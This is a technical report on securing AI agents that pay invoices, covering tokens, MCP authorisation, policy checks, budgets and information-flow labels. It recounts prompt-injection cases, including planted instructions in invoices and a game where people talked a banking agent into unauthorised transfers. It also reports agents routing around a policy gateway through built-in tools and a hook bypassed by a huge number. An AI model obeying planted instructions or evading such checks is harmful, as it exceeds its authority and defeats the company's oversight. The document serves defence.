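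Prakash implemented the protocol in two programming languages and measured its overhead. Each extra hop added 340 to 380 bytes, and verification took under a millisecond even after five hops. In a test with several agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time.

The protocol also rejected all 600 attacks across six categories. That is good evidence that the code enforces the protocol's rules, although Prakash designed both the protocol and the tests. The result doesn't show how the protocol would handle a deceived agent that stays within its permissions.

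OAuth token exchange can record the original chain through nested actors, so Prakash overstates its weakness by writing that it leaves no such record. However, the authorisation server writes the whole record, so the record is only as reliable as that server. In Prakash's protocol, each agent signs its own step, which gives an investigator better evidence of who passed on what.

Tokens that work offline are harder to revoke. A service that never contacts a central server cannot detect a cancelled token unless the company also distributes a list of cancelled ones. Token exchange is simpler for agents inside one company, which already has an authorisation server, and Prakash also prefers OAuth for ordinary access within a single organisation. Tokens that agents can narrow are more attractive when agents create many short-lived helpers or work across companies that share no server.

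### When nobody is present, or several people are

The invoice agent may also run at 2 a.m., when Maria is asleep. It is better for the agent to act under its own authority then, because if it kept renewing Maria's token, the log would attribute to her work that she never started. The agent's own token lists the agent as the subject and has no separate actor. The agent can do only what is allowed by both its own permissions and a standing task grant from its owner. It can pay small invoices overnight, but the $7,400 invoice waits for Maria.

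An unattended program can use OAuth's client credentials method to obtain a token in its own name. The gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe strictly separates unattended programs from users, so an unattended program can never obtain a user's token. Without that separation, a scheduled job could read any employee's mailbox by claiming to act for that employee.

Some systems accept only a service account, even when a person starts the action. The gateway then checks whether that person may use the service account before it attaches the account's credential. Kumar and colleagues think most simple designs fail here, because without the check anyone who can reach the tool could do everything the service account can.

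An agent that serves several people needs a separate token for each of them, and it must keep their work apart. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

Unfinished work can leak in the same way. Suppose Maria starts a batch of payments and the system labels it batch-118. If Daniel's session sends that label, the system shouldn't open her batch. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends linking each label to the user identified by a verified token, so that knowing or guessing the label is not enough to open the batch. The company should also clear the agent's working memory between users, because a model could repeat Maria's information to Daniel without calling any tool.

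### Asking for consent on another device

Sometimes an agent needs a person's consent when that person isn't using it. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), usually shortened to CIBA, describes a way to request it. The agent sends the login system a request that identifies the person, and the login system contacts their phone. The person proves who they are and accepts or refuses. If they accept, the agent can collect a token from the login system, or the login system can send it one.

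The request can include a short message, such as a random code, that appears both on Maria's phone and on the screen where the request began. She can compare the two to make sure she isn't consenting to someone else's request. The agent can also ask for an expiry time so that an old prompt doesn't stay on her phone.

CIBA alone isn't enough for the $7,400 payment, because the message has to be short and consent to a scope such as "payments:approve" could cover any payment. Liu and colleagues propose adding a signed record of what the screen displayed and how the user confirmed it.

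Otsuka and colleagues argue that CIBA can't keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take. They are right if a person has to consent to every tool call, but volume is less of a problem for Maria, who would get a prompt only for larger payments and changed bank details.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, which shows wide interest but not how many companies use MCP securely.

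Authorisation is optional in the current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026. Under MCP's *Authorization* (2026), tool servers that agents reach over the web should follow its OAuth rules, while a server that communicates directly with a program on the same computer should get its credentials from that computer's settings. The rules are detailed, and many are mandatory once a server adopts them, so Kumar and colleagues, writing in August, go too far when they complain that MCP "says nothing binding" about who may make a tool call. But a server can still leave the rules out, so a company should check each server before connecting an agent to it.

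If a server adopts the rules, the agent's software must name that server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. The server also must not pass the agent's token on to another system, such as the payment system. If it did, the payment system might wrongly assume that someone had already checked the token, and its log could show the wrong source for the request. The server should instead obtain a separate token for the payment system.

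Consent needs similar care when one MCP server connects many programs to an outside service. The service may record that Maria approved the server and not ask her again, which would let a malicious program use her earlier consent. The server must therefore ask her to approve each program separately.

The Model Context Protocol also lets an agent request more permissions as it works. If a token lacks a scope, the server can refuse the call and list what is missing, and the agent's software then requests a new token with both the old and new scopes. Keeping the old scopes avoids repeated requests, but it means an agent's authority can grow throughout a long task. The company's authorisation server should refuse any scope outside the task grant, and the agent should start each task with a fresh token.

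The Model Context Protocol has two official extensions for cases that its main specification handles poorly. One is for agents that run without a user, and the other lets a company manage employees' access centrally through its login system. Both are off by default, and the agent's software has to support them. The main specification does not list token exchange among its underlying standards, so a company can follow it and still have tokens that name only Maria. If the company wants tokens to name the agent as well, it has to arrange that itself.

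### Which specifications are finished

Token exchange and CIBA are finished, but most of the work specific to agents is not finished. Much of it is in drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which lapses after six months unless updated.

George Fletcher, a participant in the IETF OAuth group's meeting on 1 June, reported 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, an "overwhelming amount", according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). Fletcher had used Anthropic's model Claude to find and evaluate the drafts.

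Some of these drafts address gaps that Maria's company would notice. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) would have made the consent request identify the particular agent requesting access. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a verifiable record of each hop in the delegation chain that would also prevent agents from gaining privileges along the way. A draft by Kasselman and others (2026) has separate sections for agents acting with a user's authority and agents acting with their own.

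| Specification | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Token exchange | Finished IETF standard |
| Fernandez and colleagues | CIBA | Final since September 2021 |
| Model Context Protocol | Authorisation for tool servers | Published July 2026, but builds on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft |
| Liu and colleagues | Combined framework for agents | Individual draft, expires 7 January 2027 |
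| Kasselman | Authentication and authorisation of agents | Draft, expires 7 January 2027 |
| McGuinness | Consistent use of "act" | Individual draft, marked to expire 1 November 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | Chains of delegation | Individual draft, marked to expire 18 September 2026 |
| Thilina and Dissanayaka | Consent for a named agent | Expired and archived |
| Prakash | Tokens that agents can narrow | Research design with working code |

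Maria's company can build what it needs on token exchange, adding its own rules to intersect permissions and narrow them at each hop. If it uses a feature from one of the drafts, it should keep that code separate from the payment service, because the field names and checks may change before anyone agrees on a standard.

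## Checking every action before it runs

A valid token lets the payment service confirm that the invoice agent is acting for Maria and may propose payments. Each tool call still needs a separate check, before the payment system acts on it, to decide whether that particular payment should go ahead.

### Why access to a tool is too broad a permission

The simplest rule for an agent is a list of the tools it may use. This is often enough for tools that only read public information, but not for a payment tool, which can send $90 to the office stationer or $90,000 to a stranger. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that a network rule letting an agent reach the payments system does not limit which payments it makes.

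The rule therefore has to cover the tool call's arguments, the values the agent fills in. For a payment, the most important are the amount, the recipient and the purpose, meaning the purchase order it settles. A limit on the amount alone would still let the agent send $1,900 to a criminal. If the company also checked the recipient, the agent could still pay a genuine supplier for goods that nobody ordered.

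*Trident* (2026), a design for securing agents, includes a rule that the agent may pay at most $5,000, and only to a vendor on file. An administrator writes the rule before deployment, and neither the agent nor its user can change it. This protects the company when an attacker deceives the user as well as the model. If a convincing email persuades the user that a $12,000 payment is urgent, the user still can't raise the limit to allow it.

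### Deciding and enforcing

Two components carry out the check. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a proposed action, refuse it or send it for review. Every action must pass through the policy enforcement point, which carries out the decision.

Keeping them separate lets a company write its rules once and enforce them in several places. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, describes four:

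- a wrapper around each tool inside the agent's own program
- a gateway in front of a tool server
- a proxy that handles the agent's network traffic
- a hook, which is a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call

The wrapper is the easiest to add, and *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies a system that uses one. But it runs inside the agent's process, which Oswal and Cadeddu consider the weakest place for a check, because a fault or attack that affects the agent can also affect the check. A gateway or the payment service is a better place to enforce payment rules.

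Shaw built a system with all four enforcement points and ran the same test cases through them, though not every point could handle every case. The decisions made by the gateway, proxy and hook matched the wrapper's in all 1,865 comparisons. However, Shaw found a serious defect in the hook. If an argument contained a whole number of about nine quadrillion or more, the hook never consulted the decision point. Under the default setting, the hook didn't stop the call. With the system set to fail closed, the hook refused the call but left no record of a decision.

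An agent could bypass the policy and the decision point by writing one very large number, even though both were correct. A company should therefore set every enforcement point to fail closed, meaning that it blocks any action it cannot check, and test each one separately.

### One check, step by step

Here is how the check would handle the $7,400 invoice:

1. The agent sends a tool call to pay $7,400 to the new account. The enforcement point intercepts it before it reaches the payment system. It takes the agent's identity from the authenticated connection and Maria's from the signed token, and ignores any name that the agent has written into the request.
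2. The enforcement point validates the arguments. The amount must be a positive number of dollars and cents, the supplier and invoice numbers must have the right format, and the call may contain no unexpected fields. Without this step, a negative amount would pass every upper limit.
3. The decision point looks up the facts it needs in the company's own systems. These include the supplier's account on file, the open purchase order, earlier payments of the same invoice and Maria's approval limit.
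4. The decision point evaluates every rule against the arguments and the facts.
5. It returns one decision, with the reasons and the version of the policy that it used. Here the decision is "review".
6. The enforcement point holds the call in its exact form until Maria responds. If the decision had been "allow", it would have forwarded the call unchanged, and the payment system would have sent the money.

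The third step is the easiest to get wrong. The agent may say which invoice to pay and where to send the money, but it shouldn't supply the facts that the company uses to judge the request. Suppose the agent fills in a payment tool field called "bank_details_changed". If the model has misread the invoice, or followed an instruction planted in it, it could enter "false", and the payment would pass even a correctly written rule. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applies a similar principle in its system, which keeps tools that change records locked until other tools have confirmed the facts that the policy requires, along with the user's consent where the policy asks for it.

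The lookup also works only if the agent can't edit the supplier's record.

### The payment policy and three cases

In plain pseudocode, the policy for Maria's agent could look like this:

```text
When invoice-agent proposes a payment for a user:

REFUSE  if a required fact is missing or a lookup failed
REFUSE  if the amount is above $10,000
REFUSE  if the amount is above the user's own approval limit
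REFUSE  if the task does not cover this invoice
REFUSE  if the invoice matches no open purchase order
REFUSE  if the company has already paid the invoice

REVIEW  if the account differs from the one on file
REVIEW  if the amount is above $2,000

ALLOW   if the amount is at most $2,000
        and the account matches the one on file

If several rules apply, use the strictest result.
If no rule applies, REFUSE.
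```

Suppose that three invoices all match open orders, the task covers them and nobody has paid them yet:

| Rule | $900 to the account on file | $7,400 to a changed account | $12,000 to the account on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $10,000 | No | No | Yes: refuse |
| Above Maria's own approval limit | No | No | Yes: refuse |
| Account differs | No | Yes: review | No |
| Above $2,000 | No | Yes: review | Yes: review |
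| At most $2,000 and account matches | Yes: allow | No | No |
| Decision | Allow | Review | Refuse |

Of the three rules that apply to the $12,000 payment, two block it and one sends it for review. The policy needs an order of precedence in which a block overrides review and review overrides permission. If review overrode a block, Maria would receive a request she has no authority to approve, and she could send the money by clicking in a hurry.

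AgentBound, the framework in Kaul, Lan and Gupta's *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), uses the same precedence. An approval satisfies its review requirement but can't make a forbidden action permissible. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that runs agents and checks some absolute prohibitions before its ordinary rules, so that a broad permission can't stop those prohibitions from applying.

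The decision point should evaluate every rule, even after one has determined the result. If it stopped at the first match, it might report that the $7,400 payment needs review because of its size and leave out the changed account, which is the more important reason. The system Shaw tested returns a result for every rule.

The last two lines of the policy also protect against editing mistakes. Suppose an administrator accidentally deletes both review rules. The $7,400 payment then matches no rule, and the system refuses it. If the policy ended with "otherwise, allow", the system would send the money.

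### Roles, attributes and relationships

Companies already use several kinds of access rule. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, list three of them as foundations for controlling agents:

| Kind of rule | What it depends on | Example for the invoice agent | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based | The role of the person or program | Accounts-payable agents may propose payments | The amount, account and order |
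| Attribute-based | Properties of the caller, action, resource and circumstances | Pay without review if the amount is at most $2,000 and the account matches | Links between people and records, unless someone stores them as attributes |
| Relationship-based | Links between people, programs and records | Maria may approve invoices for departments assigned to her | Limits on amounts, unless the company adds conditions |

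The payment policy needs mostly attribute-based rules, because the amount and account change with each request. Roles still help decide which agents may reach the payment tool. Relationships become more important as the company grows. If each of forty clerks handles different departments, storing the links between clerks and departments is easier than creating forty roles.

A policy language lets administrators write such rules separately from the agent's code. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is one example. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, each policy has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that specifies who may do what to which resource, and conditions. Part of the payment policy could look like this in Cedar, with amounts in cents:

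```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"pay_without_review",
  resource == System::"payment-service"
)
when {
  context.amount_cents <= 200000 &&
  context.account_matches_file &&
  context.order_matches
};

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action,
  resource
)
when { context.amount_cents > 1000000 };
```

Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, and AWS explains that a matching "forbid" overrides any "permit". This is enough for the $900 and $12,000 payments, but Cedar can only allow or deny a request, and the $7,400 payment needs a person's approval. The company can define a second action, "request_approval", and permit it up to $10,000. If Cedar doesn't allow the agent to pay without review, the enforcement point checks whether the agent may request approval. Cedar would allow that request for the $7,400 payment and deny it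 for the $12,000 payment. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) suggests a similar division, in which Cedar or another policy engine applies the basic rules and a separate layer handles escalation to a person.

Open Policy Agent is a more general policy engine than Cedar, with its own language, Rego. It can return structured data, so a company could write a policy that returns "allow", "review" or "refuse" with the reasons. Cedar's narrower design makes policies easier to analyse. Either is suitable for a few payment rules, and the company should probably choose the one its engineers already know.

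The policy language Cedar evaluates each request independently of earlier ones. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limitation for agents whose permissions depend on the order of their actions. For these agents, a company needs either another system to supply the history or a different language. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway service that supports both Cedar and a newer language, Dogwood, whose rules can depend on earlier actions in the same session. For example, a Dogwood rule can require an approval before a transfer.

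Raghav and colleagues argue that established access rules weren't designed for agents that plan and choose their own tools. This matters less for a single payment than they suggest, because the $10,000 limit works the same way whether a clerk, a script or a model makes the request. The mismatch is a bigger problem when nobody can list an agent's possible actions in advance. Oswal and Cadeddu handle this by refusing any unknown action and recording its type and argument names, but not the values. An administrator can then decide whether to write a rule for it.

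### How a permission goes stale

Some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts and then reuse the result. This saves time, but the agent may keep permissions it should no longer have.

The hypothetical customer support example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows the danger. An organisation uses an agent to sort requests and retrieve account information. It adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on its stored authorisation decisions, so the attacker can use sensitive account-management functions. Because the organisation hasn't properly separated its agents, the attacker then reaches the ones that handle billing and refunds, takes data and manipulates payments.

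The agencies recommend using a central policy decision point to verify identity and authorisation for every request. Suppose Maria can approve payments of up to $10,000 when her company's agent starts at 8 a.m., but loses that right when she moves to another department at 11 a.m. If the agent relied on the authorisation stored at 8 a.m., it could keep paying invoices for her all afternoon. Checking her current authorisation before each payment would stop the next one after her move.

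Someone may also change the supplier's record or pay the invoice by another route while a payment waits for Maria's review. The system should therefore check the supplier's record and the invoice's status again after she approves and before it sends the money.

Fresh checks wouldn't have prevented all the damage in the support example. If the rules gave the scheduling component broad access, repeated checks would have produced the same result until someone noticed the attack and changed the rules. The organisation also needed narrower permissions and better separation between its agents.

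### A payroll agent with a payment ceiling

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. As IMDA describes it, the agent calculates salaries and government contributions, validates expense claims and pays staff. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that sets out:

- which employee records the agent may access
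- the government contribution rates that apply
- limits on expense claims, including eligible categories and daily allowances
- the maximum total bank transfer, which is the base salary plus a declared margin

Every action passes through a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that keeps its code and data separate from other software. The environment checks the action against the credential and blocks it if the credential doesn't allow it. Salary figures, identity numbers and bank details stay inside the environment, and the agent receives only reference codes for employees. Because the agent never has an employee's bank details, a planted instruction can't make it reveal them.

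The credential also expires with the payroll cycle, so it can't stay in use for months. But the ceiling limits only the total, so the company also has to check individual salaries. If base salaries come to $400,000 and the ceiling is $420,000, the ceiling alone won't catch a $5,000 overpayment to one employee.

IMDA's description is Terminal 3's account of its own system and gives no error rates. The design would be excessive for many companies. Maria's employer, for example, could enforce similar limits with an ordinary payment service. Other companies could adopt the credential more easily than the hardware. With one, a manager could authorise each week's payment run in advance, with a list of open orders and a maximum total.

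### What the tests found

Two developers have tested checks of this kind against attempts to misuse agents. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification for a signed document that lists what an agent may do and its spending limits. A hook compares each tool call with the document before the tool runs. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the software and ran the test.

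The test was a public game in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, the policy allowed transfers to any merchant and set high limits. Participants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). In 202 attempts, the model never tried to make a transfer. At the hardest level, the policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero. None of the 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

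The results at the easy level are good evidence that people can often talk a model into making a payment. No attempt succeeded at the hardest level, but the policy there would have refused a legitimate payment too. This suggests that participants found no way round the check, but it isn't evidence that the check could tell good payments from bad ones. Participants also chose their own levels, and they mostly tried to persuade the model rather than attack the software around it. A policy like Maria's, which has to allow some payments, would be a harder and more useful test.

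*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent and checks the user's identity, the tool, its arguments and the rate of use. Kodathala, who works at SportsVision AI, both built and tested the gateway. The main experiment used 15 models and eight attack scenarios adapted from a study of failures by real agents. Each model faced each scenario five times, and Kodathala counted the model as failing if it made the dangerous tool call even once.

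Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model tested, refused in four, and two other models refused in only three. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models made. Kodathala acknowledges that this was bound to happen, because the policy reserved those tools for the agent's owner and the test treated the caller as someone else. Still, the experiment shows that the quality of the model made no difference to what reached the tools.

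Kodathala also ran the eight attacks through a content classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It flagged only four. The others were ordinary-looking requests for actions that the caller had no right to take. An email that gives a new bank account may contain no harmful language. Eight prompts are too few to estimate how often classifiers fail, but they illustrate why a filter for harmful text can't replace a check on authority.

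In another experiment, Kodathala compared the full gateway with a simplified version that checked arguments but didn't verify who had sent each message. Across nine attack scenarios, the full version blocked all nine and the simplified one blocked four. In the five it missed, the attacker impersonated someone who was allowed to use the tool. Kodathala wrote the simplified version to resemble Uchibeke's design and didn't run Uchibeke's software, so the result is better evidence for verifying users than for choosing one product over the other.

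The most informative test for a payments team used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Kodathala gave the gateway a list of known payees and tested two models on 20 combinations of task and attack in each condition. The gateway blocked seven tool calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and when there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks each model completed fell from 100% to 80%.

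Neither model let an attack succeed even without the gateway, so the gateway had no successful attacks to prevent, and it made the agents less useful. The check may still help with other models or against other attacks. But the loss of usefulness shows the drawback of a policy that can only allow or refuse an action. Maria's company sends payments to new accounts for review, so a payment after a genuine change of bank details is delayed rather than refused.

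### What a check can miss

A decision point applies whatever rules it has, including wrong ones. An example in AWS's *policy integration* permits transfers of "less than $10,000". If Maria's company copied it, the system would refuse a payment of exactly $10,000, which she is allowed to approve. The company would soon notice that mistake, but a missing rule is more dangerous because the payments it lets through look normal. AWS's service can turn plain-English rules into Cedar and check for policies that are too broad, too narrow or impossible to satisfy. It can't detect that someone typed $20,000 when the company meant $2,000, so the finance team should still work through examples on both sides of each limit.

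The check also can't stop actions that bypass it. In tests with two agent programs, Kodathala left the agents' built-in file, web and command tools switched on alongside the gateway. The models used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action and never called the gateway. Kodathala recommends scanning the agent's settings for such tools, blocking every network route except the one through the gateway, and keeping credentials where the agent can't reach them. Keeping credentials out of reach is the strongest of these measures, because an agent that finds another route to the payment system still can't authorise a payment. In Maria's case, the company must also stop the agent from opening a browser in which she is already logged in to the bank.

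Delay is a smaller problem. On one laptop, Shaw measured a median decision time of 39.5 milliseconds through the wrapper and 91.8 through the gateway. Uchibeke reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a cloud service, excluding network travel time. Kodathala reports at most 0.03 milliseconds for the gateway's own decision. The three measured different things, so their figures can't be used to rank the systems. All these delays are short compared with the 1.1 to 12.5 seconds that Kodathala's model calls took.

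If the decision point fails and the system correctly fails closed, every agent that depends on it stops making payments. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company builds such a system, accept this interruption and say the decision point must be as reliable as the most critical process it controls. Failing closed is an easy choice for accounts payable because most invoices can wait an hour.

Oswal and Cadeddu also say that simpler checks inside the agent's program are enough, but only if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, deals with nobody outside the organisation, and no outsider will ever need proof of what it did. Maria's agent has a small set of actions, but it pays suppliers and reads their emails, so it needs the separate check.

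Kaul and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an agent may have permission to do something and still be wrong to do it. In their example, an agent may issue refunds up to a limit, but a refund within that limit may still need a manager's decision or the customer's consent, or fall in a period when the company has suspended refunds. AgentBound therefore adds two sets of rules to the ordinary permissions. The agent's owner writes one set, on how the agent should behave. The other describes each action's effects on the system that receives it, including whether anyone can reverse the action.

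Kaul and colleagues are right about the problem, but they overstate how much AgentBound differs from ordinary authorisation. A policy engine can check the date, the customer's consent or a manager's approval if another system supplies the facts. AgentBound's extra rules also work only if someone has thought to write them, and the researchers have not yet published test results. Separating these rules from ordinary authorisation may still be useful in a large company, where the security team could set the payment limit and the finance team could decide when payments should pause.

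No set of rules will catch every harmful action. A company can catch invoices for goods that never arrived by requiring a delivery record, but only after someone notices that the rule is needed. Checking each action separately also misses harm that builds up across several actions. Four payments of $1,900 could each pass without review and together send $7,600 to a supplier that a reviewer would have questioned.

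## Limiting combinations of actions and the use of untrusted data

Ten payments of $1,900 are each within the agent's $2,000 limit, but they total $19,000, nearly twice the largest payment Maria may approve. This could happen if a supplier with a large open order split one bill into ten, or if the agent got stuck in a loop.

### Budgets and rate limits

A cumulative budget limits the total over a period. Maria's company could add these rules to its payment policy:

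```text
REVIEW  if this payment would bring unreviewed payments
        to the same supplier above $5,000 in 7 days
REVIEW  if this payment would bring all unreviewed payments
        above $15,000 in 24 hours
REVIEW  if the agent has already paid 20 invoices in the past hour
```

The first two $1,900 payments go through. The third would bring the supplier's total to $5,700, so it and the remaining seven wait for Maria. If the ten payments go to ten different suppliers, the daily budget stops the eighth.

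The hourly rule is a rate limit, most useful against loops. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends rate limits, budget caps and circuit breakers for agents that manage computer infrastructure. Circuit breakers halt an agent when its activity looks abnormal. The paper reports no measurements, so a company has to set its limits from its own payment history.

An agent with a per-session budget gets a new budget each time it starts a session, and two agents with separate budgets can spend twice as much as one. If a daily budget resets at midnight, an agent can spend two days' budget within a few minutes around midnight. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this.

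All of these rules need a record of each payment's time, amount and supplier, and whether anyone reviewed it. The agent must not be able to edit this record. If the decision point can't read it, the payment shouldn't go ahead.

A correct rule can fail when two agents act at once. Suppose a supplier has received $1,900 this week, and two copies of the agent each propose another $1,900. Each check calculates a new total of $3,800 and allows the payment, but the supplier receives $5,700 in total. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, calls this stale authorisation, because the system acts on a decision after the facts behind it have changed.

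The decision point can prevent this by reserving the money. It checks the total and adds the new payment to it in a single database step, and releases the amount if the payment later fails. Checking and sending one payment at a time would also work, but unrelated suppliers' invoices would have to wait for one another.

Peng's MasuGate system protects the relevant totals without holding up other payments. In a scripted purchasing workflow with no language model, it prevented violations of shared budgets and stock limits that two existing governance toolkits allowed in the configurations tested. The experiment shows that these violations can happen, but it doesn't measure how often they would affect a company like Maria's. If all payments go through one database, an ordinary database transaction gives the same protection, although the budget rule is then hidden in the payment code.

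### Rules about order

Some combinations of actions are dangerous because of their order. Updating a supplier's bank details and paying a supplier are both routine, but an agent that can change the details and then make a payment can send money to any account. The company could require review of any payment that follows a recent change of details, whichever agent made the change. This requires a record of changes made by every agent with access to supplier data.

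An ordering rule can also require certain steps before a payment. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a policy engine that permits only certain sequences of tool calls and can tie a call's arguments to earlier results. A simplified rule for invoices might be:

```text
find_order(invoice)           gives order
then get_supplier(order)      gives supplier
then pay(account = supplier.account, amount <= order.unpaid)
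```

The engine records which steps the agent has completed and what each lookup returned. It blocks the payment until both lookups have finished, and then allows payment only to the account in the supplier's record.

In Sapien, a separate model writes a new policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything else. Across four models, the number of tasks agents completed with the policies was within a few percent of the number they completed without them. Tiffany and colleagues then checked whether each policy would permit an attack by a fully hijacked agent. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark that Kodathala also used, and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. The test is demanding, but the policies would still have permitted up to 38% of the Toolathlon attacks.

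An agent with a single job doesn't need a new policy for every request, so Maria's company can write the sequence of actions by hand, but it still has to write it correctly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and finds that none of their enforcement mechanisms deals with mistakes in writing the policy.

Another option is to check the whole plan before the agent starts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates an agent's plan into a diagram of its possible states and uses a program called a model checker to test every path. This can find a missing step as well as a forbidden one. For example, a rule could require that every payment held for review ends in approval, rejection or return to the supplier. The checker caught all seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, while a simplified version of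 an older system, CaMeL, caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows what the method adds rather than which system is safer overall.

### Following the account number from the email to the payment

Unlike budgets and ordering rules, information-flow control restricts how an agent can use a value based on where the value came from. It labels data by source, keeps track of the labels as the agent works, and blocks sensitive uses of untrusted values. Anything calculated from several values takes the label of the least trusted one.

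In the case of the $7,400 invoice, the rule could be that the account in a payment must come from the supplier's record or from a person who has verified it:

| Step | What happens to the new account number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It arrives in an emailed invoice | Untrusted |
| 2 | A model extracts it from the invoice | Untrusted |
| 3 | Code removes the spaces and stores it in a variable | Untrusted |
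| 4 | The agent puts it in the account field of a payment call | Untrusted |
| 5 | The enforcement point checks the label against the rule | Untrusted, so the payment stops |

Nikolaou and colleagues' stricter rule forbids taking either the recipient or the amount of a payment from an untrusted source. This would block every invoice payment, because the amount also comes from the email. The example rule in *ToolFence (2026)* has a similar problem, because it takes both the recipient and the amount from the user's request and allows only one payment. It works for a request like "send Anna $50" but not for "process today's invoices".

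The company therefore needs a safe way to accept some untrusted values. Code can compare the invoiced amount with the unpaid part of the purchase order and mark the amount as acceptable if it is no larger. Maria can mark the account number as acceptable after confirming it with the supplier by phone. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) call this endorsement in *The LLMbda Calculus* and make it an explicit step that an auditor can find.

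Checking the account number against the supplier's record would also have stopped this payment, unless another agent had already copied the new number from the email into that record. If the system stores labels with its records, the copied number is still labelled untrusted and the system still stops the payment.

Labels are easy to lose. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserted it into a longer text. Information can also leak through a program's choices. If a program sends one message when a balance is high and another when it is low, the recipient learns something about the balance without receiving the number.

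A language model makes labelling harder still, because nobody can tell which parts of its input influenced a particular word of its output. Once the model has read a stranger's email, the system has to treat everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted. If the system blocks payments based on untrusted data, an agent that reads invoices and makes payments in the same conversation would soon be unable to make any payments.

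### Separating the agents that read, plan and execute

The usual solution is to split the work among three components. A reader processes the invoice but has no tools. A planner uses Maria's request and the tool descriptions to plan the actions, and has no access to the invoice. An executor, which can be ordinary software, carries out the plan and fills in the values. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the basic arrangement in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern, with one privileged model and one quarantined model.

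The separation fails if the reader can send the planner free text, since a planted instruction could travel in it. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. For the $7,400 invoice, the reader's message might be:

```json
{
  "document_type": "invoice",
  "order_number": 48213,
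  "amount_cents": 740000,
  "account": "value-17"
}
```

The document type comes from a fixed list. "value-17" is a reference that the system creates, and the executor replaces it with the account number when it makes the payment call. The planner can pass the reference on but can't read the account number.

Limiting the size of the message also limits an attacker's influence. *L3M (2026)* describes a reader that must answer with one of three preset words. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information, provided its timing and any failures convey no extra information.

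Jacob and colleagues tested typed messages in a shopping agent, a calendar agent and an agent that fixes software bugs, and the success rate of attacks fell to zero in all three. Their shopping agent's reader turns each customer review into scores, so a review can't pass instructions to the buying agent. A dishonest review can still produce a high score, and the researchers don't try to solve the problem of false information. Similarly, a message field that requires a number would accept 740000 whether or not the company owes the money.

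Free text passed between agents is also a problem, even when each agent is secure on its own. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read a database containing a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent put a summary of the results into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent private data to an outsider.

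The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the software refuse any instruction that contains tool results. They tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels. The 0.2% figure may understate the risk, because all of those successful attacks crossed between agents in this way, and an attacker who knew about the gap could target it.

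### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test of whether a design needs this kind of separation. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to process untrusted data, access sensitive data and take consequential actions shouldn't run unsupervised. Maria's agent does all three, since it reads strangers' emails, uses the company's financial records and sends money.

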